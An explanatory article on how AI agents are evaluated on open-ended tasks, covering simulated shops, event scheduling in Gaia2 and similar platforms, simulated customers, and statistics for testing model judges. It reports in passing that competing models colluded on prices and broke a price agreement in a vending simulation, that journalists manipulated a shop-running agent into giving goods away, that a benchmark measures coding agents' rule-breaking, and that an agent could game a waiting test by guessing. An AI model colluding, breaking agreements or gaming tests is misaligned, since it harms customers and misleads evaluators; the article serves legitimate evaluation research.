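# Evaluating AI agents on open-ended tasks: environments, events, human judges and model judges

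## The parts of an open-ended agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database, and reading the results. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task and judging how well it did. This is easy for a short task with one known answer, because a program can compare the agent's answer with the correct one. Open-ended tasks, such as running a shop or publishing an app, have no such answer, so evaluators have to build an environment for the agent to act in, decide what happens in it, and judge the result. They now often give each of these jobs to another language model, and how far the score can be trusted then depends on how well those models do them.

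### A shop for a month

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can manage a small corner shop for thirty simulated days. The *task* is the instruction to run the shop and finish the month with as much money as possible. The *starting state* is the shop's situation on the first morning, with $1,000 in the bank, half-empty shelves and a list of suppliers. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and turns its text into orders and price changes. A *budget* limits the model's effort, measured in messages, dollars or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

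The *environment* is everything the agent can observe and change, together with the rules that govern how it changes. An agent running a shop, for example, might cut the price of milk and sell more of it. Changes the agent doesn't cause, such as a heatwave, a late delivery or a rival opening across the street, are *events*. The evaluator may script events for fixed days, tie them to conditions or leave them to chance. If a language model writes complaint letters from the shop's customers, the environment also includes a *simulated user*. The *stopping rule* determines when the attempt ends, for example on day thirty or at bankruptcy.

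A *run* is one attempt at the task, from start to end. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call, observation and change of state. A *grader*, which can be a program, a person or a model, turns the trajectory into a verdict or a number. The same agent may do well in one run and badly in the next, so the evaluator repeats the run and combines the results (*aggregation*).

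Terms vary between sources. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". Anthropic also points out that an agent evaluation always measures a model and its harness together.

Researchers have built shops much like this one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a single vending machine. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has one agent run twenty machines for half a year.

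| Part | Backlund and Petersson | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Run one vending machine | Maximise the net assets of 20 vending machines |
| Starting state | $500 in cash | 40,000 yuan, empty shelves, an empty warehouse |
| Harness | A simple loop with a 30,000-token window and three memory stores | An existing harness called Pi, 18 tools, a notebook that the agent can rewrite |
| Budget | 2,000 messages per run | A daily limit on interactions |
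| Environment | A machine, a storeroom, a search engine, suppliers on email | Five kinds of site, one shared warehouse, 1,372 products, 35 yuan per site visit |
| Events | Weather, weekday and season effects, random noise in sales | Weather, holidays, random swings in demand that persist across days |
| Simulated people | Suppliers, whose emails GPT-4o writes | None; a formula generates the customers |
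| Stopping rule | 2,000 messages, or ten days in a row without paying the $2 daily fee | The end of day 180 |
| Grader | A program that adds up cash and unsold stock at cost | A program that adds up cash and unexpired stock at cost |
| Aggregation | Mean and minimum of five runs | Mean and standard deviation of three runs |

Small choices in such a list change what the score means. Backlund and Petersson capped messages rather than days, so an agent that used more messages per day had fewer days to trade. The model that lasted longest, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached day 222. Shi and colleagues gave every agent the same number of days to earn money.

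### Why an answer key fails

A task is open-ended when many routes lead to a good result, many different results count as good, and conditions change on the way. For example, one agent running a shop may do well selling cheap snacks in bulk, and another selling a few expensive ones. An answer key that listed only one of these shops as correct would fail the other. Changing conditions make an answer key even harder to write. The agent sees only the sales of what it stocked at the prices it set, so its information and its best next move differ from run to run, and nobody can specify in advance how many crates it should order on day twelve.

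Even a narrow task can have reasonable solutions that its answer key doesn't allow for. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while solving a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. Anthropic is judging its own model here, and the airline might well have preferred the answer in the key. Someone has to decide whose interests count, and when a test uses an answer key, its author has already made that decision.

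Exact matching is still the usual way to score a language model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, 17.1% used a model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

The shop task is easy to score in money, since a program can add up net worth whatever strategy the agent followed. But nobody knows the highest net worth the shop allows, so the figure is hard to interpret on its own. Shi and colleagues also ran a conventional program that restocks by textbook inventory formulas, which finished with about 211,000 yuan. Although all fifteen agent runs ended above the starting cash, only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program, with a mean of 309,000 yuan. The other four agents averaged between 92,000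 and 148,000.

### The formal picture

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of such test worlds, describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The name is heavier than the idea. At each step *t* there are a few ingredients:

- a state *sₜ*, which is everything true of the shop at that moment, including customers' tastes and the goods on the delivery van;
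- an action *aₜ*, usually a tool call or a message;
- a transition rule P(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*), which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action;
- an observation *oₜ*, the part of the state that the agent gets to see.

"Partially observable" means that the agent's observations omit part of the state. For example, an agent running a shop sees the till receipts but not how many people left because the shop had no milk. The agent chooses its next action from the history of what it has seen and done. Events are part of the transition rule, so the state can change regardless of what the agent does. In some tests, such as Gaia2, it changes while the agent is still thinking.

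A finished run is then a trajectory τ = (*s₀*, *o₀*, *a₀*, *s₁*, *o₁*, *a₁*, …, *s_T*), and grading is a function G that takes τ and returns a score or a verdict. Li and colleagues, who are concerned with training as well as testing, attach a reward to every single step. An evaluation can do with one grade for the whole. For the vending machines of Shi and colleagues the function is

G(τ) = B + Σₖ cₖnₖ,

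where B is the cash at the end, cₖ the unit cost of product *k*, and nₖ the number of unexpired units still on shelves, in the warehouse or in transit. This G looks only at the last state. A grader who wants to know whether the agent lied to a supplier has to read the middle of τ as well. The reverse mistake is to read only the agent's words. Anthropic gives the case of an agent that announces a booked flight, where the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

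### Simulated user, umpire, judge

A language model can have three roles in an evaluation. A *simulated user* plays a person the agent deals with, and so produces some of the agent's observations. An *umpire* determines during the run what follows from an action, and so serves as the transition rule. A *judge* reads the finished trajectory and serves as G.

The umpire is the least familiar of these. Suppose the agent hires an accordionist to play outside the shop. The code has a rule for price cuts but not for live music, so a person or a model must decide how many extra customers come in. Li and colleagues distinguish "symbolic" environments, which run on written rules, from "neural" ones, in which a network produces the next state. Written rules are more reliable, but a network can respond to almost anything the agent thinks of, which open-ended tasks seem to require.

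Many tests mix the two, and the mixture is easy to miss. In the test by Backlund and Petersson, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails and set three numbers for each product: a reference price, a normal level of sales, and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Ordinary code then used those numbers to calculate each day's sales and added up the score. GPT-4o's guesses about demand therefore affected every sale, although the final dollar figure doesn't show that a model was involved.

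Shi and colleagues fitted their simulated customers to six months of sales records from 99 real machines. In a replay of eight held-out weeks, the simulated total came within 0.7% of real sales. The weekly errors for individual machines were much larger, at 47% of sales, but still below the 61% of a naive forecast. They set the price elasticities by hand and did not test them against data.

Umpires and judges both issue rulings, and one model could do both jobs, but an umpire's mistakes also change what happens in the rest of the run. Suppose the umpire rules that the accordionist brings in 300 customers when 30 would be a generous estimate. Cash rises, so the agent reorders stock and hires him again, and the rest of the month builds on the error. A flawless judge would then correctly give the month a high score. Rereading the trajectory can't show what would have happened after a sensible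 ruling, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole run.

A judge's mistake doesn't change the record of the run, so another judge can read the same trajectory later, and an evaluator who knows how often the first judge errs can correct the overall success rate. Judges are also easier to test than umpires, because experts can label finished runs and compare the judge's verdicts with their labels. An umpire's ruling is right if it matches what would have happened in a real street, and usually nobody knows what would have happened. Li and colleagues report that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that there is still little research on how closely environments resemble reality.

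### Testing a grader

To test any grader that passes or fails runs, an evaluator needs *reference labels*, verdicts that count as correct for the purpose, usually from experts. Imagine 200 runs of a hard version of the shop task, in which the agent succeeds only if the shop ends the month in profit with no customer cheated. By the reference labels, ten runs succeeded. A model judge reads all 200, with this result:

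| | Run succeeded | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 8 | 12 (false passes) |
| Judge fails it | 2 (false fails) | 178 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column below shows results for the same judge, with the same error rates, on an easier task where 100 of the 200 runs succeed.

| Measure | Definition | 10 of 200 succeed | 100 of 200 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
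| Agreement | Correct verdicts as a share of all runs | 93% | 87% |
| Precision | Share of passed runs that succeeded | 40% | 93% |
| Recall | Share of successful runs that the judge passes | 80% | 80% |
| False pass rate | Share of failed runs that the judge passes | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| False fail rate | Share of successful runs that the judge fails | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.50 | 0.74 |

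On the hard task, the judge agrees with the experts 93% of the time, but most of the runs it passes are failures. It reports a success rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. Because there are 190 failures, even a small error rate among them produces more false passes than there are real successes. A grader that failed every run without reading it would have a higher agreement rate, 95%.

Cohen's kappa is an attempt to discount this kind of cheap agreement. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, it is

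κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here the judge passes 10% of runs and the experts pass 5%. If both gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.5% of runs and both fail 85.5%. Pₑ is therefore 0.86, and κ is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.50. The grader that fails every run gets a κ of zero. Gaps between raw agreement and κ are common in practice. Among the studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, one has a raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59 on the same data.

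Kappa can mislead when the cases being judged are rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash's judgments had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another. The second kind hardly ever occurred, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero. A kappa this low could mean that the judge is bad or that there were too few violations to test it. The safest practice is to publish all four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

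Precision and recall also show whether a grader tends to be too lenient or too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic graders with expert labels on the runs of web-browsing agents. No model judge got above 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed had failed. The fixed rules that came with the web benchmarks tended to be too strict. Their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a judge built on the newer model o4-mini reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench, but its recall was only 47.8%. Those models are old now, but a grader that passes fewer failures will still often reject more successes.

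### From single questions to real shops

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges the methods for testing language models in five steps. The examples and weaknesses here come mostly from the essay version of the paper.

1. Single-turn questions, such as the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA. They are cheap to grade, but people seldom bring a model multiple-choice questions.
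2. Open-ended chat, such as WildBench. This captures more nuance, in short conversations only.
3. Agent benchmarks that score the outcome alone, such as SWE-bench, where agents repair real software and tests check the repair. They record whether the agent finished and ignore how.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis, where someone also reads the trajectories and can catch shortcuts. The tasks are still predefined and the setting is still a sandbox, closed off from the world.
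5. Open-world evaluations: one or a few long tasks, as a rule in real settings, in which people may help the agent past incidental obstacles and then study its logs closely.

The borders between steps are loose, because a task's step can depend on how it is graded. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand. Most published results come from a model-graded version, which Kapoor and colleagues place near the third step. The shop belongs on the third step when it is graded by closing cash, and on the fourth once someone reads the trajectories.

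In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the firm that Backlund and Petersson founded, had a Claude agent run a real shop in an office. Anthropic reports that the shop made a profit each week in the second phase. Staff of the *Wall Street Journal* then talked the agent into giving everything away, which simulated customers driven by a formula would never have tried to do.

A single run of one open-world evaluation, in which an agent took an app through Apple's App Store review, cost about $1,000. This expense limits the number of runs, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that luck in a run can then outweigh the difference between two agents, so open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They accept this because they think ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Developers can train agents for any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically,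 which inflates scores. But an agent that could otherwise do the job may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to screen out bots.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that such an ability is called a "construct" because nobody can measure it directly, the way they can measure height. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For the shop, the phenomenon is skill at running a business, the task is running the shop for thirty days, the metric is closing net worth, and the claim is "this agent can run a shop". One statistical check is whether scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less closely with scores on tests of different abilities. Bean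 and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

The vending-machine evaluations show that a correctly calculated score can fail to measure what it is meant to. In the highest-scoring run that Backlund and Petersson recorded, the agent kept ordering new goods while its storeroom filled up, which they read as "some degree of mismanagement". The score valued that stock at its purchase price, so unsold goods still counted as wealth. Shi and colleagues charge rent on stored goods and write off whatever expires, which makes hoarding expensive. Yet their richest agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had by far the worst pricing by their own measure, forgoing about 30 yuan of profit per machine per day, while the others lost between one and five. That figure depends on price elasticities they chose themselves, so it measures pricing skill only in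 the market they assumed.

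## Environments that change while the agent works

In most agent tests, the environment changes only when the agent acts. If an agent spends ten minutes on an email to a supplier, its inbox is the same when it finishes. To make the environment change on its own, an evaluator needs a store of events, a rule for when each one happens, and a way to tell the agent about it. *ARE* (2025) describes Agents Research Environments, a platform built by engineers at Meta that supplies all three. Gaia2, a test made up of errands for a phone assistant, runs on it.

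### Apps, events and a clock

An ARE environment is a collection of *apps*. Each app is a set of tools that share one store of data, so the tool for sending an email and the tool for deleting one work on the same mailbox. Some tools only read the data, and others change it. Each tool belongs to the agent, the user or the environment. When a friend writes to the user, the simulation calls one of the environment's tools to add the message to the chat app.

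A scenario's designer schedules such events in advance. An event can have an absolute time, such as one minute after the start, or a time relative to another event. The designer also connects events with arrows to form a dependency graph, and an event happens only after every event that points to it. Suppose a restaurant should confirm a booking two minutes after the agent asks for a table, and a guest should drop out once the confirmation has arrived. One arrow runs from the request to the confirmation, and another from the confirmation to the guest's message. If the agent never asks for a table, the confirmation and the guest's message never arrive. The arrows may not form a loop, because none of the events in it could ever happen.

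A *conditional event* happens once the state of the world meets a condition, which the simulation checks at intervals. For example, the simulation cancels the user's taxi only if the user has booked one.

The agent learns of events through its tools or through notifications. A notification policy lists the events that produce an alert, and the harness adds any waiting alerts to the model's input before each step. The platform has three policies. The lowest covers only messages from the user, and the highest covers every event, including new goods in a shopping app. Gaia2 uses the middle one, which covers events such as incoming emails, calendar changes and cancelled rides.

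An agent can still discover an unannounced event by looking for it. In an example from *ARE*, a user wants the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and give it to the father. The agent asks the mother in the chat app and looks for her answer there, but she replies by email. Under the middle policy, an alert points the agent to the email. Under the lowest policy, the agent would have to think to check the inbox, which would make the same event a harder test.

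The platform counts the time a model takes to respond as simulated time. It pauses the simulation during each response, times the response, and then moves the simulated clock forward by the same amount. Any event due in that interval happens before the agent's action takes effect. Timing only the response keeps server outages out of the measurement. An agent with nothing to do can call a *wait* tool, which makes the simulation jump from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes. The clock stops when the agent reports back to the user and starts again with the next message or event.

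The scheduling itself seems reliable. *SCLATE* (2026) introduces another event scheduler and compares it with Meta's software by running the same agent on 50 Gaia2 scenarios in each. All scheduled events arrived in the same order on both, each within two seconds of its scheduled time.

### The cost of thinking in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 800 scenarios set in ten simulated worlds, called universes. Each universe is the contents of a phone belonging to one fictional person, such as a retired French physics professor, with twelve apps and 101 tools. A language model wrote most of the contents, which run to at least 400,000 tokens per universe. The scenarios fall into five groups of 160, each testing one ability: carrying out instructions, searching, handling ambiguity, adapting to changes, and acting on time. Human annotators wrote the scenarios and the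 correct solutions, and a checker compares the agent's changes with those in the correct solutions.

Froger and colleagues created a further 320 scenarios by making two altered copies of each of 160 existing ones. One version replaces the apps with other agents, which the main agent has to message to get anything done. The other version adds noise. By default, tool calls fail with a probability of 0.1, some tools change their descriptions or the form of their inputs, and ten random events arrive per minute, such as emails from people unconnected to the task. Because the noise is irrelevant to the task, the annotators' solutions remain correct and can be reused.

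High enough levels of noise lower scores. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2% of the subset with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% with the default level and 8.1% with high noise. However, the amount of noise an agent encounters depends on how many tool calls it makes and how long it takes. If each call fails independently with a probability of 0.1, an agent that makes five calls has a 59% chance of encountering no failures, and an agent that makes twenty has a 12% chance. A slow agent also receives more stray emails than a fast one.

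The scenarios that test whether the agent acts on time last at most five minutes. In one, the agent asks some colleagues who will order the cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An action counts as on time if it happens between 5 seconds before it is due and 25 seconds after. Froger and colleagues ran these scenarios in two modes. The default mode uses the clock described above, so time spent thinking counts. In "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model took to produce it.

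The table shows the results alongside the scores for carrying out instructions. The words in brackets are GPT-5's settings for how much it reasons before answering. The last three rows come from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models.

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Acting on time, default | Acting on time, instant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9% | 5.2% | – | Froger and colleagues |
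| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7% | 2.3% | – | Froger and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2% | 0.0% | 34.4% | Froger and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% | 26.7% | Froger and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 4.4% | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6% | 2.1% | – | Yang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.2% | 1.2% | – | Yang and colleagues |

As GPT-5 reasoned more, it carried out instructions better but missed more deadlines. At the high reasoning setting, it failed every timed scenario in the default mode but passed about a third of them in instant mode, where thinking takes no time. Slowness therefore explains a good part of the failure, but not all of it. Some of the remaining failures may come from the harness, which allows only one tool call per step, while some scenarios require several actions within the same few seconds. Froger and colleagues also tried a harness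 that makes calls in parallel. It cut GPT-5 (low)'s average time on these scenarios by 207 seconds, but the model's success rate fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

The default score depends on the provider's servers as well as the model, since the clock measures how long each response takes to generate. The same model on faster hardware could meet more deadlines. Instant mode counts a response as taking one second, even if the model deliberates for minutes. The instant score is more useful for studying whether a model understands deadlines, while someone deciding whether to let an agent order cabs needs the default score, measured on the servers the agent will use.

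Newer models still fail most of the timed scenarios. GPT-5.5 passed 96.2% of the search scenarios but only 4.4% of the timed ones, no better than the 5.8% GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored in the original tests. Yang and colleagues don't report instant-mode scores, so it's unclear how many of these failures come from slowness and how many from poor judgment about when to act.

### Three sources of change

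The simplest way to make an environment change is to play back a list of events. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. In a typical task, the agent watches a jobs page and applies for a role if the advertisement mentions a particular piece of software. Each task has a fixed list of events covering ten minutes. A *speed factor* divides every time on the list, so a factor of 0.25 stretches the same events over forty minutes. Playback begins when the agent's browser opens the site, so an agent that is slow to start up loses no time.

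Because the time of the awaited event is known, Maldaner and colleagues could measure how quickly agents reacted and how much waiting cost. They gave GPT-5.4 one of two waiting tools. The first pauses the agent for a set number of seconds. The second compares the page with its earlier version every second and returns control to the agent when a relevant change appears. On the forty-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 56 times out of 100 with the first tool, at a median cost of $4.65 per task, and 69 times out of 100 with the second, at a median of $0.48.

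A fixed window also lets an agent pass by guessing. Maldaner and colleagues point out that an agent could simply report after nine and a half minutes that the event had happened. To discourage this, they include twenty tasks in which the event never happens, so any report is wrong, but the agent could still pass other tasks by guessing. The awaited events occur at times drawn uniformly between 10 and 600 seconds, so an agent that never looked at the page would still pass about 36 of the 38 tasks that require only watching. GPT-4o, which did look, passed 46 or 48 of all 100 tasks, depending on the waiting tool. Reaction times are worth publishing next to success rates because the guessing agent's slow reactions would expose it.

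An evaluator can add events to existing tasks instead of writing new ones. Yang and colleagues do this with DynaWeave, software that starts from a task in which only the agent's actions change anything. A language model proposes plausible events of three kinds: the user revises the request, something in the environment changes, or news arrives from outside, such as a typhoon warning for the user's destination. The model then specifies what each event alters, what triggers it, and whether the agent gets full, partial or no notice of it.

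An event can occur at a set time, with some probability at each step, or in response to an action by the agent. Tying an event to an action lets evaluators place it at a precise point in the agent's work, which a scheduled event would match only by chance. For example, somebody else can book a hotel room just after the agent has checked that it is free and before the agent can reserve it.

The grader has to change when the task does. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the updated grader checks for 16:00. If a meeting room becomes unavailable, the agent must find another room, because the user still wants the original time. These changes apply only in runs where the event occurred. Yang and colleagues also test some graders by checking that they reject a solution to the old task and accept one adapted to the event.

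This method produces pairs of tasks with the same tools, data and starting request, one static and one changing. If an agent solved 70% of the static versions and 45% of the changing ones, the 25-point drop would partly reflect how well it handles change. But part of the drop would come from the extra work, since the events are designed to make the obvious solution fail. A third version, in which the hotel room is already taken when the agent starts, would help to separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues have so far used their 2,095 scenarios for training and have not published scores on such pairs.

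Their clock adds a fixed duration for each tool call and doesn't count the time an agent spends thinking. This keeps the timing the same on every computer, but an agent would not be penalized for the slowness that ruined GPT-5's timed runs. Training on these scenarios did little to help agents act on time. The small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.0% to 1.0% on Gaia2's timed scenarios.

In Vending-Bench, the vending-machine test by Backlund and Petersson, the changes come from a random market. Simulated time advances only when the agent acts, and each day's news, such as what customers bought, arrives in one batch every simulated morning. The second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent and deliveries that are delayed or fail, and its headline score is the average of five runs.

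Scores on Vending-Bench 2 are hard to date exactly. An unsigned web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with an average final balance of $7,204, ahead of GPT-5.4 with $6,144. Vending Times reported a more recent result, from a competitive version, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. The models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

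The $11,182 is not comparable with the solo scores because a rival's price cut is also an event in the competition, and an agent's balance depends on which rivals it faced.

### Scripted or random events

Scripted events make agents easier to grade and compare. Every agent faces the same event, such as a late delivery, on the same day, and the script's author can decide beforehand what a good response would be. If an agent fails, the evaluator can rerun the situation to look for the cause.

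But anyone scripting a long task has to assume something about what the agent will have done before each event. Gaia2's annotators assumed, when planning later events, that the earlier turns had gone as intended, so Froger and colleagues run the checker after each turn and start the next only if the agent passed. This saves money and prevents nonsensical events, such as a reply to an email the agent never sent. It also means that an agent that makes an early mistake never gets the chance to notice and repair it, though recovering from mistakes is a large part of long tasks.

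Developers can also train on published scripts. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on Gaia2's public scenarios, dividing the 800 scenarios by universe so that training and testing used different phones. But Meta asks developers to run the same public set and upload the results to its *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, so a model trained on all 800 scenarios could appear there with a score on those 800. Splitting by universe removes familiar names and emails but leaves familiar patterns, such as the friend who answers a proposal by suggesting another time.

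The other weakness of scripts is that they cover only the events the evaluator thought of. An agent that copes with twenty scripted emergencies may fail at the twenty-first. Random events can produce combinations that no author would have written, such as a heatwave in the week when two suppliers fail. If every test uses new random numbers, the agent also can't memorise a fixed sequence of events.

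Randomness has its own drawbacks. An agent may do well because the weather happened to be favorable. Rare events may also not occur. Something with a 1% chance per day happens in only 26% of thirty-day runs, so roughly three runs in four don't test how the agent would handle it. And the grader must be able to score whatever happens. Random events therefore suit tests like Vending-Bench, where the score is an amount of money. They work poorly with an answer key unless, like Gaia2's noise, they leave the correct answer unchanged.

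For most purposes, a mix of scripted and random events seems best. The evaluator scripts the kinds of event, so that every run includes a failed supplier, for example, but randomly chooses which supplier fails, when, and for how long. The evaluator can then publish the program that generates the events but keep the random numbers for the official test secret, so developers know which kinds of event to prepare for but not the details of each one.

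### The same luck for both agents

When events are random, two agents being compared should face the same ones if possible. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An evaluator can therefore run both agents with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and compare their results for each seed. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers.

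The benefit is easy to calculate. Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two agents' scores from run to run, and ρ the correlation between their scores on the same seed. The variance of the difference in one pair of runs is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Suppose both standard deviations are 20 points. With separate seeds, the scores are independent (ρ = 0), and the variance of their difference is 400 + 400 = 800. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 800 − 2 × 0.6 × 400 = 320. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so shared seeds give the same precision with 320/800, or 40%, as many runs. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 4 points, the evaluator would need 50 runs of each agent with separate seeds, but 20 with shared seeds. At $1,000 a run, the 60 fewer runs would save $60,000.

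The saving comes from the variance that the two agents share. Of each agent's variance of 400 in this example, 240 comes from the luck of the seed, which affects both agents equally, and 160 comes from everything else, including the randomness in the model's own answers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared luck and leaves a variance of 160 + 160 = 320. Shared seeds therefore improve only the estimate of the *difference* between agents, not the estimate of either agent's own average, which twenty mild summers would still inflate. The evaluator also has to calculate the uncertainty from the differences within pairs, because a formula that treats the runs as independent would overstate it.

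Two runs with the same seed can soon have different random events. Suppose the code for the corner shop takes all its random numbers from one sequence, which begins 0.62, 0.41, 0.15, 0.78. A number below 0.2 causes a heatwave when the code is deciding the weather, or a late delivery when it is deciding the outcome of an order. The first morning's weather takes 0.62 in both runs, so there is no heatwave. Agent A then places one order, which takes 0.41 and arrives on time. The next morning's weather takes 0.15, and there is a heatwave. Agent B places two orders on the first day, which take 0.41 and 0.15, so the second is late. The next morning's weather takes 0.78, and there is no heatwave. Agent B's extra order has changed the weather, and from then on the random events in the two runs no longer match.

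The remedy is to give each source of chance its own stream of random numbers, with one for the weather, one for each supplier and one for the customers. Agent B's extra order then uses up a number from the supplier's stream without changing the weather. Calculating each number from the seed, the name of the source and the day is safer still, because skipping a draw then doesn't change any other number. The supplier's delay for day five is set whether or not anyone orders that day. Similarly, if the code draws the highest price each passer-by would pay for milk, rather than whether they buy, both shops face the same customers. A customer with a limit of $2.40 buys at $2.20 in one shop but not at $2.60 in the other, and the difference in sales comes from the agents' pricing.

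Separate streams can't keep the runs alike in every respect. The same heatwave raises sales for an agent with drinks in stock but doesn't help one that has sold out. An event that helps one agent and hurts the other can even make the correlation between their results negative, and sharing seeds then increases the variance of the difference. If a language model writes the suppliers' emails, two agents that negotiate differently will get different replies even with the same seed.

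Runs can also differ when the environment's clock advances with the model's real thinking time. *ARE* describes its environments as deterministic for a given starting state and seed, but in Gaia2's default mode the timing of each action depends on how long the model took to respond. The same agent may therefore see an email before booking a taxi in one run and after booking it in the next. Instant mode and DynaWeave's fixed durations avoid this but ignore real delays.

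The correlation is therefore likely to fall as runs grow longer and the agents' choices accumulate. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance in the example is 640, and the evaluator still needs 80% of the runs. A small pilot with shared seeds would give a rough estimate of the correlation before the evaluator runs the full comparison.

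## Language models in the role of users and colleagues

In many tests, the agent has to deal with a person, such as a customer who wants a refund or a colleague who dislikes the first draft, and that person is the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Hiring someone to play the role in every run is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use a language model instead. The agent's score then depends partly on how that model behaves, including how much it tells the agent unprompted and how it reacts to mistakes.

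### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer service. The agent works for an online shop or an airline and has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

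At each turn, the simulator reads the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes the next message. It can't see the agent's tool calls, just as a customer on the phone can't see the clerk's screen. When it judges the matter finished, it ends the run by sending a fixed stop signal. A checker then compares the database with the one correct final state and looks for the two amounts in the agent's messages.

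Each instruction must allow only one correct outcome. If Mei Davis's instruction didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated user might name a different one in each run, and the final database would differ too. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the instructions for tasks it rarely or never solved.

Simulated customers still make mistakes. In one run, the customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should cope with them. Only a comparison with real customers can show whether the simulator makes mistakes as often as they do, and of the same kinds.

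In *τ-bench* the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. To fix a phone, for example, the agent may have to explain to the customer how to turn off airplane mode. The customer's tools report the actual state of the phone, so the simulator has to make up less about it. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone.

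A simulated colleague reviews an agent's work instead of requesting a service. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents long projects, such as programming a board game. If the work meets six of its ten rubric criteria, the simulated colleague returns the four failed criteria with reasons. For 50 runs, experts compared this feedback with explanations written by other experts and rated the agreement 4.69 out of 5. The check shows that the feedback is accurate, but a real colleague would seldom have the grading criteria. An agent that improves after such feedback might therefore improve less after ordinary comments.

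### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and compared their behaviour with the people's in four respects:

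- Communication style. People sent messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o in 1.0%. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of turns, and people in 15.3%.
- Information. Simulators tend to give more details, and to give them earlier. In one task, GPT-4o got its air purifier returned in three turns, while a person took eight.
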